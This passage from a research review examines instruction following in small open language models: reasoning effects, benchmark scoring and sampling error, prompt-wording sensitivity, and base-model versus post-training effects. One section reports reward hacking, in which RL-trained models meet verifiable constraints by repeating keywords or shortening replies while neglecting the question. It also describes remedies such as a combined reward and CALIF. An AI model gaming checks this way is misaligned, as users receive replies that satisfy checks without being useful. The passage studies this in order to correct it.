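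Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. When they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The rise in compliance supports their explanation and suggests that part of the problem is easy to fix at inference time.

The training data in this experiment contained no constraints for the model to follow, so the result shows what happens when a developer neglects instruction following during reasoning training, which fairly describes how some released models were trained. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, OpenThinker3-7B, whose developers stopped after SFT on reasoning, scored 51.7 on IFEval, and DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-7B scored 59.6. Olmo 3 Think scored 77.9 after SFT alone and 88.2 after reinforcement learning on mathematics,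 code, chat and constraints together. Reasoning and compliance can evidently improve together if the training includes both. The comparison also supports the instruction-data view, since most of the gap between OpenThinker3 and the finished Olmo 3 was already present after SFT, although the two have different base models.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, later separated the effect of reasoning from that of training by running the same models on IFEval with reasoning switched on and off. Every Qwen3 model did slightly worse with reasoning, by 0.55 to 3.52 points. Three of four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family did slightly better and the fourth stayed level.

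These averages are small, but many individual results changed, with 11.6% of prompts switching between pass and fail in Qwen3-8B. Reasoning helped with constraints that require planning, such as counting across the whole reply or coordinating its parts, but hurt with those that depend on exact form, where one stray comma is enough to fail. Hunyuan-7B gained 10.6 points on planning constraints and lost 9.2 on exact form, and its total did not change. Senthil Kumar defined the two groups after seeing Qwen3's results, which would normally make the split suspect, but all four Hunyuan models then showed it too. Longer answers explain much of the loss on exact form, which shrank from 8.5 points to about 2 among pairs of answers of similar length.

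If this is right, a benchmark's mix of constraints determines whether reasoning appears to help. Ettinger and colleagues' scores for Qwen3 8B fit the pattern. The model scored 37.1 on IFBench with reasoning and 29.3 without, but on IFEval it scored 87.4 with reasoning and 86.3 without. IFBench has many constraints on counts and ratios, which a model can work out in advance. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* also reports higher IFBench accuracy with reasoning. The Qwen3 models also did better with reasoning in *Inverse IFEval* (2025), which tests instructions that go against habits a model learned in training.

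The reasoning itself remains hard to control. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether several open models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as which language to use. Even the best model complied in fewer than a quarter of cases. This isn't very surprising, because developers mostly reward the final answer.

### Meeting the constraint and neglecting the question

The most serious objection to this kind of training is that it can reliably produce the wrong behaviour. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a prompt asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices and requires at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. Their trained model repeated the highlighted keywords over and over without addressing the question.

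This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. The team's final Tülu 3 model improved by 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench, but its AlpacaEval score for general quality fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores on school mathematics and general knowledge dropped by only one or two points, so the model could still answer questions, but training had made it prioritize the constraints.

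Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect more directly in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five settings, using program checks as the reward. Average compliance on IFBench rose from 27.0 to 44.9. A judging model that saw the request without its constraints rated reply quality from one to ten, and its average rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

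Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because obeying an odd rule will often make a reply a worse answer to the plain question. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already met the constraints before training and so had no compliance to gain. In one of the five settings, the average reply shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy is to add a second opinion. If V is the reward from the program checks and S is a reward model's score for the whole reply, the final reward is

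F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7,
F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7,
F = V if V ≤ 0.

A list of keywords now receives a lower reward than a proper answer that includes them. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, close to its starting score. IFEval fell from 92.2 to 86.1, still five points above the starting model. But IFBench fell from 44.6 to 30, against 25.5 before this training. Most of the improvement on unfamiliar constraints was lost, and it is unclear how much of it had come from replies that nobody would want.

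Yoon and colleagues' own method, CALIF, keeps somewhat more. Before training, the model writes one reply to each request with the constraints and one without them. The team measures how probable each reply is as an answer to the request alone, and these two values become a lower and an upper limit. During training, a reply that satisfies at least one constraint earns a bonus if its probability falls between the limits. A less probable reply keeps only the reward from the program checks, and a more probable one gets nothing. The upper limit is there because repetitive text is very easy to predict. When the team rewarded probability without a limit, replies grew to 1,677 tokens on average and their quality dropped to 1.91. For Qwen3-1.7B, the main results on IFBench were:

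| Reward | Compliance | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| (Before reinforcement learning) | 22.2 | 3.98 |
| Program checks | 41.4 | 2.16 |
| Program checks, with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model | 23.0 | 3.98 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 |

About a third of the gain in compliance remains when quality must stay the same. On three other benchmarks, which use detailed grading criteria instead of program checks, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons and training on program checks alone in only 14. Those figures probably matter more than the IFBench score to a developer whose customers ask ordinary questions.

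Mixing in other kinds of training also helps. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on constraints alone raised IFEval and lowered AlpacaEval, while a mixture with mathematics, code and chat, with a model judging the chat replies, kept both high. Fewer than a third of the final prompts for either 7-billion-parameter model were about constraints. Mixed training does not fully prevent the loss of reply quality, though. Yoon and colleagues compared three Olmo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning, and in all three, compliance with IFBench's constraints rose and reply quality fell.

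A high instruction-following score can reflect a developer's priorities as much as a model's ability. Pyatkin and colleagues produced two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model that scored almost 15 points apart on IFBench, and the lower-scoring version gave better answers.

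## The view that much of the difference comes from measurement

Two teams from Ai2 have published different IFEval scores for OLMo 2 Instruct. Pyatkin and colleagues reported 61.7, while Ettinger and colleagues reported 72.2 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The difference is almost as large as the gap between the better and worse groups of small open models. On the measurement view, many published gaps come partly from how the models were tested, and the models differ less than their scores do.

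### Two scores for one model

Both scores for OLMo 2 could be right if they belonged to different versions. Pyatkin and colleagues don't state the size of their model or the scoring rule behind the 61.7. But *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report for the family, gives IFEval scores for every size and training stage:

| Size | After SFT | After DPO | Final Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50.5 | 67.1 | 70.1 |
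| 7 billion | 66.9 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| 13 billion | 68.6 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| 32 billion | 72.4 | 83.8 | 85.6 |

None of these is close to 61.7, and even the smallest finished model scores eight points higher. (One of the models in the Olmo 3 data-mixing ablation also scored 61.7, but Ettinger and colleagues trained that one separately.)

A stricter scoring rule is also an unlikely explanation, because it should have lowered other models' scores too. Pyatkin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 74.7, slightly more than the 73.4 it received from Ettinger and colleagues. On IFBench, OLMo 2 again scored ten points lower in Pyatkin and colleagues' tests, 16.7 against 26.7. Something in their setup probably lowered OLMo 2's scores in particular. A wrong chat template could have that effect, but the published details aren't enough to confirm it.

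The discrepancy also affects how to interpret their experiment. Reinforcement learning on constraints raised OLMo 2 Instruct's score to 74.5, which is almost 13 points above 61.7 but only about 2 above 72.2. If the template caused the discrepancy, part of the gain may have come from the model adapting to the template.

Outsiders have trouble checking such things even when a model is fully open. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a standard way to report test results, uses the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct as an example. Its team often had to search cited papers and benchmark websites to find which metric a score used. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. *OLMES* (2024), which proposes a standard for running them, lists published scores for Llama 2 7B on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, that range from 43.2 to 53.7.

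The disagreement was even larger for Rnj-1 Instruct, which Ettinger and colleagues left out of their comparison. They measured 16.1 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while the model's developer, Essential AI, reports 43.3. On two coding tests, their scores were 4 and 11 points below the developer's. Their software doesn't run the code Rnj-1 tends to write in reply to ordinary requests. Essential AI recommends a system prompt to stop this behaviour, but it did not close the gap. Leaving the model out was reasonable, but their table therefore omits a small model whose score depends heavily on the setup.

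Other scores differ little between evaluations. Dong and colleagues measured 73.0 on IFEval for Qwen2.5-7B, within two points of both Ai2 teams' scores. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, they measured 87.6, while Ettinger and colleagues measured 87.4. Dong and colleagues always took the most probable next token and had corrected some faulty prompts, whereas Ettinger and colleagues sampled at random and averaged three runs. The two Qwen models were about 14 points apart with either method, so measurement can't explain the gap unless both setups share the same bias.

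### Scoring rules and test settings

IFEval produces four scores. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met. Suppose three prompts have one, two and three constraints, and a model misses only one constraint, in the third prompt. Its instruction-level accuracy is five out of six, or 83%, but its prompt-level accuracy is two out of three, or 67%.

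Each of these scores has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also checks copies with the first line, last line or some formatting marks removed, so it can only raise a model's score. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a response that passes the loose check but fails the strict one because it opens with "Sure, here is the answer:" before valid JSON. The strict result matters more to a developer whose software has to read the JSON.

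Dong and colleagues use prompt-level strict accuracy, while *2 OLMo 2 Furious* uses prompt-level loose. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives both levels, strict and loose, but adds a rule that a response scores zero if it is in the wrong language, incoherent or very repetitive, however many constraints it meets. The rule would catch some of the keyword lists that reinforcement learning can produce. Some teams also change the prompts. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), on training a Finnish model, leaves out 31 prompts that ask for other languages and reports results on the remaining 510.

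Testers also choose how to run the model:

- **System prompt.** Some chat templates, including Qwen2.5's, insert a default system message. Dong and colleagues keep it where it exists and otherwise leave the system message empty. A team that removed it would be testing a slightly different assistant.
- **Chat template.** Template markers that the scoring software doesn't expect can ruin a score, as happened in Ettinger and colleagues' midtraining trial.
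- **Output limit.** Ettinger and colleagues allow 32,768 tokens and acknowledge that some models would probably do better with more. *LexInstructEval* (2025), a test of constraints on words, allows 16,384 for reasoning models and 8,192 for others.
- **Reasoning text.** Ettinger and colleagues delete the reasoning before scoring. Without this step, a single comma in the reasoning would fail a response to a prompt that forbids commas.

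Changing one of these settings at a time for the same model would show how much each affects the IFEval score. Published comparisons usually differ in several settings at once, and in which team ran the test.

### A scorer that missed the answers

Karmakar and Chatterjee isolated the effect of a scoring rule after finding a fault in their software. In one version of their ARC-Challenge prompt, they asked models to reason step by step and put the letter of the answer on the last line. The scorer counted a response as correct only if the response, or its last line, began with the right letter. Many responses ended with a sentence such as "The correct answer is B."

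They then scored the same reasoning with two better methods. In one, a program searched the text for phrases that announce an answer. In the other, the model continued from its reasoning with a single letter, A, B, C or D. The table shows accuracy for each method and, for comparison, average accuracy with the four prompts that didn't ask for reasoning.

| Model | Prompts without reasoning | Original scorer | Search for the answer | One forced letter |
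|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.751 | 0.098 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.842 | 0.180 | 0.848 | 0.862 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.705 | 0.198 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.783 | 0.128 | 0.748 | 0.766 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.897 | 0.104 | 0.710 | 0.896 |

The original scorer put all five models below the 0.25 expected from random guessing. Changing the scorer raised average accuracy by 61 to 67 points. It also changed the models' ranking, with Qwen-2.5-7B moving from fourth under the original scorer to first under the forced-letter scorer.

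Qwen-2.5-7B sometimes repeated itself until it reached the 256-token output limit, which caused errors in the program that searched for its answer. Forcing the model to answer with a letter recovered another 19 points. A reader who saw only the 0.710 figure would conclude that reasoning makes Qwen-2.5-7B much worse at science questions, when it makes almost no difference.

If a scorer missed a tenth of one model's correct answers and none of another's, the error would be much harder to notice than a score below random guessing. It would also produce a gap of the size that people usually try to explain by differences in training.

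### Sampling error

Even a perfect scorer leaves some uncertainty, because a benchmark is a sample of the prompts it might have contained. The 95% margin of error for a score is about

margin = 1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of prompts passed and n is the number of prompts. It comes to 3.4 points either way for a score of 80% on IFEval's 541 prompts, and 5.2 points for 30% on IFBench's 300. Comparing two models adds their uncertainties:

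margin of the difference = √(margin₁² + margin₂²).

Two models that score near 80% on IFEval have to be about 4.8 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the gap. Near 30% on IFBench, they have to be about 7.3 points apart.

Ettinger and colleagues compare seven small models, which makes 21 pairs. By this formula, 14 pairs differ by more than the margin on IFEval. Qwen3-VL 8B, Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B are all clearly ahead of the other four models, and Granite is just ahead of OLMo 2 and Apertus. On IFBench only six pairs differ by more than the margin, two of them barely, and all six match one of the same three leading models with Granite or Apertus. Olmo 3's twelve-point lead over Qwen2.5 on IFEval is too large to be chance, but its four-point lead on IFBench could be.

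With 21 comparisons, about one pair would differ by more than the margin even if all seven models were equally good, so differences that barely exceed it deserve little weight.

Averaging repeated runs reduces a different source of error, the randomness in a model's replies. Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 models three times each and found that IFEval scores had an average standard deviation of 0.88 points between runs, compared with 0.22 for MMLU. If two models are tested once each, this randomness alone can shift the difference between their IFEval scores by about 2.4 points either way. Averaging three runs per model reduces that to 1.4.

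A paired test gets more out of the same prompts. Two models usually find many of the same prompts easy and the same ones hard, so comparing them prompt by prompt removes much of the uncertainty. If b is the number of prompts that only the first model passes, and c the number that only the second passes, then

paired margin = 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Suppose one model passes 455 IFEval prompts and another passes 433, a difference of 4.1 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a margin of error of 4.6 points, so the difference could be chance. But suppose also that only the first model passes 50 of the prompts and only the second passes 28. The paired margin of error is then 3.2 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

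This calculation needs each model's result on every prompt, which a table of averages doesn't provide. Karmakar and Chatterjee gave all their models the same 500 examples per task and compared the results example by example. They also recommend keeping the full text of every response so others can rescore it with a different rule.

### Where the instruction stands

The same audit tested where to put the instruction in the prompt, a choice that test reports rarely mention. In one version, the instruction and the list of labels came before the text to be classified, and the request for an answer came after it. In the other versions, the instruction stayed next to the question. The table gives accuracy on news items (AG News) and film-review sentences (SST-2).

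| Model | AG News, instruction adjacent | AG News, instruction moved | SST-2, instruction adjacent | SST-2, instruction moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.747 | 0.276 | 0.842 | 0.620 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.818 | 0.474 | 0.921 | 0.860 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.787 | 0.338 | 0.923 | 0.488 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.739 | 0.416 | 0.884 | 0.434 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.892 | 0.660 | 0.897 | 0.832 |

Accuracy fell in all ten cases, by between 0.061 and 0.471. The smallest drop, for Phi-4-mini on SST-2, has a 95% interval of 0.034 to 0.088, so even that drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

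On SST-2, the five models score within 8 points of each other when the instruction is adjacent and 43 points apart when it isn't. Gemma-3-4B drops from first place to fourth. The choice of template therefore determines whether a tester would find five models of similar quality or large differences that need explaining.

The effect was mostly limited to short texts. On the two sets of exam questions, moving the instruction changed accuracy by between −0.063 and +0.043. On MNLI, a test of classifying how two sentences are related, only two of the five models clearly got worse. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a model could treat a short sentence far from its instruction as text to either classify or continue, though they didn't test this. Mistral-7B scored 0.434 on SST-2, below the 0.5 expected from guessing between two labels, so it may often have written something other than a label.

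A developer who orders a prompt this way will get worse results from Mistral-7B, so these drops are real, unlike the faulty scorer's errors. They become a measurement problem when two teams compare scores from different prompt orders, or when one team uses a single order and treats the result as a fixed property of the model.

### Equivalent wordings of one requirement

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the task and the check the same and changed only how the prompt worded the constraint. Their test, WISE, consists of 100 short factual or explanatory tasks that require an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Each model answered every task three times with each wording. The results below are averages over eleven models.

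| Wording (N is the required number) | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

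Negative wording isn't the whole explanation, since "Do not fail to" did no harm. In a separate test of nine models, a positive sentence that mentioned the number only at the end lowered compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%. When the requirement was valid JSON with certain fields, a wording with "avoid" did better than the plain one (20.6% versus 13.1%).

Averages also hide large differences between models. With the last wording in the table, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 82.3% to 79.0%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 54.7% to 4.7%. The change in wording widened the gap between them from 28 points to 74.

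In a second experiment, Zhan and colleagues tried four more wordings. The most disruptive, "Use no word count except N", reduced compliance to 18.7% and reversed the order of 24.1% of the pairs of models. Some reversals would have happened even without a change in wording. Both experiments included the plain wording, and although its average compliance hardly changed (49.5% and 49.2%), their tables show that 5 of the 55 pairs of models (9%) switched order between the two runs. The mildest new wording reversed 7.4% of pairs, no more than repeating the plain wording did. The most disruptive wording reversed well over twice as many as repeating the plain wording, so it did affect the ranking.

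The effect extends beyond confusing sentences like "Use no word count except 8", which few developers would write. Five people judged whether each wording required exactly N words, and all agreed that both the plain wording and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" did. The models still complied 12 points less often with the second wording.

Most of the models in WISE are large or closed, so these percentages may not apply to models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The closest to a small open model is Qwen 3.6 35B A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters. Its score fell from 26.7% to 16.7% with the worst wording in the table.

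### Hosted and compressed models

Many people test open models through a hosting provider instead of on their own hardware, so their results also reflect the provider's software. Zhan and colleagues accessed all their models this way. They left Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.6 out of the main results of one experiment because they couldn't match the service's configuration to that of an earlier run.

Their tables suggest that a mismatch also affected a model they kept. DeepSeek Chat complied with the plain wording 36.3% of the time in the first experiment, 34.0% in the second and 49.3% in the third. With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", it scored 13.3%, 12.0% and 26.3%. The other eight models in the third experiment changed much less on the plain wording. Zhan and colleagues don't identify the cause, but the provider may have changed the model or its settings between experiments, because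 the name "deepseek-chat" refers to a service rather than a fixed version of a model. A 13-point change under one name and one prompt is as large as the gaps that the other explanations are meant to account for.

They also excluded two Gemini models from their main results. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to write about three words even when the prompt required twelve. The team could not rule out that their software had failed to collect the whole reply, because they hadn't kept the raw data. The scores alone would not show whether the model couldn't count or the software had lost most of its reply.

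Quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, is another possible source of differences. People who run small models on a laptop often use 4-bit copies, but Karmakar and Chatterjee tested every model at 16 bits, on one type of processor and with one program for running models. They warn that the probabilities a model assigns to tokens may differ on other hardware or software. Their results therefore don't show how much worse a 4-bit copy would follow instructions, or whether the loss would vary between models. Testing several models on IFEval++ at both 16 and 4 bits would answer both questions.

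### Rigid scoring and real sensitivity

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim for the measurement view. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that much of the apparent sensitivity of language models to prompts comes from scorers that fail to recognise correct answers in an unexpected form. They tested seven models, including four open ones of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with twelve versions of the prompt, and scored the answers first with conventional rules and then with another language model as the judge. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional rule compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options instead of using a written reply.

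On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under the conventional rule, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005, and the ranking of models also became more stable. The table shows how closely the rankings of the four open models agreed across prompts, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Test | Conventional rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|
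| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions produced rankings as stable as the judge's, at about 0.96 for both. This suggests that the scorer doesn't have to be a judge, as long as it accepts every correct answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee's repaired scores support the same conclusion.

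Hua and colleagues didn't test verifiable constraints, and their argument applies much less well to those. A judge can recognize that "B" and "The answer is the second option" mean the same thing, but a nine-word answer fails an eight-word requirement however it is judged. WISE counts every visible word, so an introduction such as "Here is" could make a good answer fail. But such introductions appeared in fewer than 0.4% of responses whichever wording was used, far too few to explain the drops. IFEval++ also uses programs to check constraints exactly, and the small models it tested still became less reliable when the wording changed.

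A lenient judge can hide the behaviour that a developer cares about. If a prompt asks for only the letter of the correct option and a model gives the right option in a full sentence, it hasn't followed the instruction, although its answer is correct. A test of scientific knowledge should accept that response, but a test of instruction following should reject it, as will software that can only read a single letter.

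Hua and colleagues' data also show more sensitivity than their averages suggest. They asked people to judge Gemma-2-9B's answers to 50 questions from each of the three tests in the table, under all twelve prompts. The verdict was the same for every prompt on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 80% of the OpenbookQA questions and 52% of the GPQA questions. The model's average on ARC-Challenge barely moved because the gains and losses cancelled out, but for a customer asking one of the remaining questions, the prompt would determine whether the answer was right.

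## Changing the base model while keeping the recipe, and the reverse

If pretraining determines how well a small model follows instructions, models with different bases should still differ in this ability after identical post-training, and models with the same base should perform similarly even after different post-training. People who credit instruction-tuning data or reinforcement learning expect the opposite. Published experiments test some of these predictions, but mostly measure accuracy rather than robustness.

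### One training method on three model families

Pyatkin and colleagues applied their reinforcement learning on constraints (RLVR) to Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Ai2's OLMo 2 model families. For each family, they trained once from the base model and once from a post-trained version. The base models have no scores before training because they lack a chat template.

| Family | Starting point | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
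|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Base model | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | Base model | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 | Base model | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | Tülu 3 after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

The third base model was probably OLMo 2. The team's results table lists OLMo 2, but the accompanying text lists Qwen3-8B. The table is more likely to be right because the team's list of starting models includes OLMo 2 and not Qwen3. If the text is right, the base-model runs cover only two families.

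On IFEval, the results favor the pretraining view. The same training raised each of the three post-trained models by between 11 and 14 points, but the gap between them only narrowed from 19.4 to 17.7 points. The models trained directly from their bases ended up 17.8 points apart, although none had been through its developer's SFT or DPO.

On IFBench, the same training shrank the range among the post-trained models from 14.6 points to 1.3. The range among the models trained from their bases was 7.5 points, just within the margin of error of about 8 points for the difference between two scores near 50% on 300 prompts.

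One might expect the reverse, because practice should even out performance on the constraints the models practiced, including IFEval's, and leave differences in general ability visible on unfamiliar ones. One possible explanation is that OLMo 2's starting scores are too low, since Ettinger and colleagues' scores for it are about ten points higher on both benchmarks. With those scores, the three post-trained models would have started only 8.9 points apart on IFEval and 6.1 on IFBench. Training would then have widened the IFEval range, and the narrowing on IFBench could be chance. If the same fault affected the tests after training, OLMo 2's final scores are also too low.

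The six final scores cover every combination of three families and two starting points, so their variance can be divided between the two factors. On IFEval, the family accounts for 96% of the variance and the starting point for 4%. On IFBench, the family accounts for 22% and the starting point for 63%, with the rest due to particular combinations of the two or chance. But nearly all of the family effect on IFEval comes from OLMo 2, since Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 are less than two points apart when averaged over both starting points.

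The base and post-trained starting points also differed in template and token limit. Pyatkin and colleagues gave the base models a template that encourages reasoning before the answer and allowed them 10,240 tokens, while the post-trained models used their own templates and had 2,048 tokens. Qwen3 8B does better on IFBench with reasoning switched on, so reasoning may explain why the models trained from their bases scored higher on that benchmark.

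The team lists one score for each combination, so the variation between training runs is unknown. A separate experiment in the same work suggests it could be large. In that experiment, a Qwen2.5 base model trained on single-turn prompts scored 55.8 on IFBench and 79.9 on IFEval, about eight points below the 87.8 in the table. The team doesn't explain how the two runs differed.

The experiment rules out a strong form of the instruction-data view, that a high IFEval score requires a separate supervised fine-tuning stage. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 reached about 88 on IFEval without any supervised fine-tuning by the team, well above the 74.7 of Alibaba's finished Qwen2.5 Instruct. That stage may still be necessary for a useful assistant. The Qwen2.5 model trained from its base scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval and 15.3 on GSM8K, while the trained Tülu 3 model scored 21.3 and 83.2.

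### A similar recipe on Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2

Ai2 developed the Tülu 3 recipe on Llama 3.1 and later adapted it for OLMo 2. Comparing the resulting models gives another estimate of what the base model contributes, without relying on the disputed score of 61.7. The Tülu 3 figures come from Ai2's download page for the model, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B*, and the OLMo 2 figures come from the OLMo 2 technical report. Both sets of figures use IFEval's loose prompt-level score.

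| Stage | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 66.9 | 5.9 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 73.0 | 8.1 |
| Final model | 82.4 | 72.3 | 10.1 |

The final gap of ten points is too large to be chance, and it is close to 12 points, the low end of the gap between the better and worse groups of small open models. But Ai2 changed some of the data as well as the base for OLMo 2, partly to use material with more permissive licences. It had also chosen the original recipe by testing on Llama 3.1, which may have given that base an advantage. Developing a recipe on OLMo 2 and then moving it to Llama 3.1 would show how large this advantage is.

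### Different tunes of one base

Several developers have post-trained Llama 3.1, and Ai2 scored their models with the same software. Hermes 3 is Nous Research's version.

| IFEval score | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.6 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Ai2's Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 83.2 | 86.0 |
| Hermes 3 | – | 76.0 | 81.9 |

Meta and Ai2 trained the Llama 3.1 8B base with different data and methods, and their models scored within two points of each other on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues later took the same base to 92.2 by training the DPO version of Tülu 3 further on constraints, so if the base has a limit on IFEval, it is well above what either developer first reached. The two sets of results are probably comparable, because Pyatkin and colleagues' scores for Tülu 3 and Qwen2.5 before that training match Ai2's to the decimal.

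At 70 billion parameters, Meta's version beats Hermes 3 by 12 points, even though both use the same base model. To make its Nemotron version, NVIDIA started from Meta's finished Instruct model and trained it to produce replies that people prefer. This raised its AlpacaEval score from 33.4 to 66.1, but it scored 79.9 on IFEval, eight points below Meta's version. That resembles the loss of compliance after RLHF in Nemotron-Cascade.

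Magpie 8B, also built on a Llama base, shows an even larger contrast. It scored 49.0 on AlpacaEval, the highest of the eight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that Ai2 compared, but only 38.8 on IFEval, 44 points below Tülu 3. Ai2 doesn't specify which Llama version Magpie started from, so a difference in pretraining may explain part of that gap. Most of it probably comes from post-training, because Magpie's data and preference tuning were aimed at general conversation.

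Even without Magpie, scores at different stages of training on the Llama 3.1 8B base span 19 points, from 72.8 after Ai2's SFT to 92.2 after the additional reinforcement learning. Changing the base under similar training produced gaps of 10 to 18 points. On this evidence, the base and the recipe can each produce differences as large as those between released models. These ranges don't establish which usually matters more, because they depend on which models the researchers compared. The 19-point range, for example, starts from an intermediate model that few developers would release as a finished assistant.

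*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied hedging, or softening a claim, rather than instruction-following, and found a larger effect from post-training than from the model family. The researchers had models reply to each other in forum discussions and counted how often they hedged. Among four versions of Llama 3.1 8B replying to Meta's Instruct model, Meta's own version hedged in 40% of replies, two stages of Tülu 3 in 28% and 29%, and DeepSeek's reasoning-distilled version in 20%.

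The DeepSeek version's hedging rate also varied by 18 points depending on which Llama model it was answering, more than any hedging gap between the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek models in a separate comparison. However, the main result depends on this one version, and the word list used to detect hedging agreed only moderately with a judging model. A model that hedges less isn't necessarily better or worse at keeping to a word limit.

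### Reliability with the starting model held fixed

Dong and colleagues provide a comparison of reliability as well as accuracy, between two 70-billion-parameter models from Meta:

| Model | IFEval | Original and three rephrasings | reliable@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 85.6 | 79.1 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 71.0 |

Llama 3.3 leads Llama 3.1 by 6.5 points on the original prompts and by 13.9 points when a model must pass all ten versions of a prompt. Llama 3.3 also loses less of its accuracy when only the wording changes. When it passes an original prompt, it also passes all three rephrasings about 97% of the time, compared with 92% for Llama 3.1.

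Dong and colleagues credit the training methodology, but that could include pretraining. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B only as a post-trained model, and people commonly assume that it shares Llama 3.1's base. If so, post-training alone raised reliable@10 by 14 points. If Meta also continued pretraining, the comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. The result may not carry over to models a tenth of the size.

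The same team ran a smaller experiment in which the starting model is known for certain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 312 steps on either Alpaca or new variants of IFEval's prompts. For the variants, they sampled replies from Llama 3.3 70B and kept the ones that met the constraints. Training on Alpaca slightly lowered reliable@10, while training on the variants raised it from about 35 to above 45, higher than Llama-3.1-8B's 41.4.

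So the choice of data can reverse the order of two small models on a measure of robustness. However, the training prompts were very similar to the test prompts. The team removed exact matches with IFEval++, but slightly different rewordings of the same requests could remain. Training on the larger model's replies may also have helped, since the Alpaca run didn't include them.

### Many base models and many datasets

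Harada and colleagues varied both the base model and the data across a large set of fine-tuning runs. The bases included OLMo, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, along with Chinese and Japanese models. The datasets covered conversation, code, mathematics and older language tasks. The team excluded two bases because of inconsistent test conditions. That left ten bases, each fine-tuned separately on ten 1,000-example datasets and scored on twelve benchmarks.

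Each dataset had broadly similar effects across the base models. Alpaca and UltraChat generally helped, mathematics data mainly helped with mathematics, and FLAN lowered most scores. The effects were especially similar among related base models, and a base model's main training language made little difference.

Some base models improved with almost every dataset, while others hardly improved at all. Two datasets could have similar effects on one base and conflicting effects on another. A developer who copies a competitor's data mix but uses a different base may therefore get a different result, even if the mix is a sensible choice for both.

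The team's further evidence that the bases respond alike is weaker than it seems. They stacked the results for all bases into one table, with a column for each of the twelve benchmarks, and found that about five underlying patterns explained over 90% of the variation. This could be mainly because scores on related tests, such as two sets of mathematics problems, rise and fall together. That could happen even if the bases respond differently.

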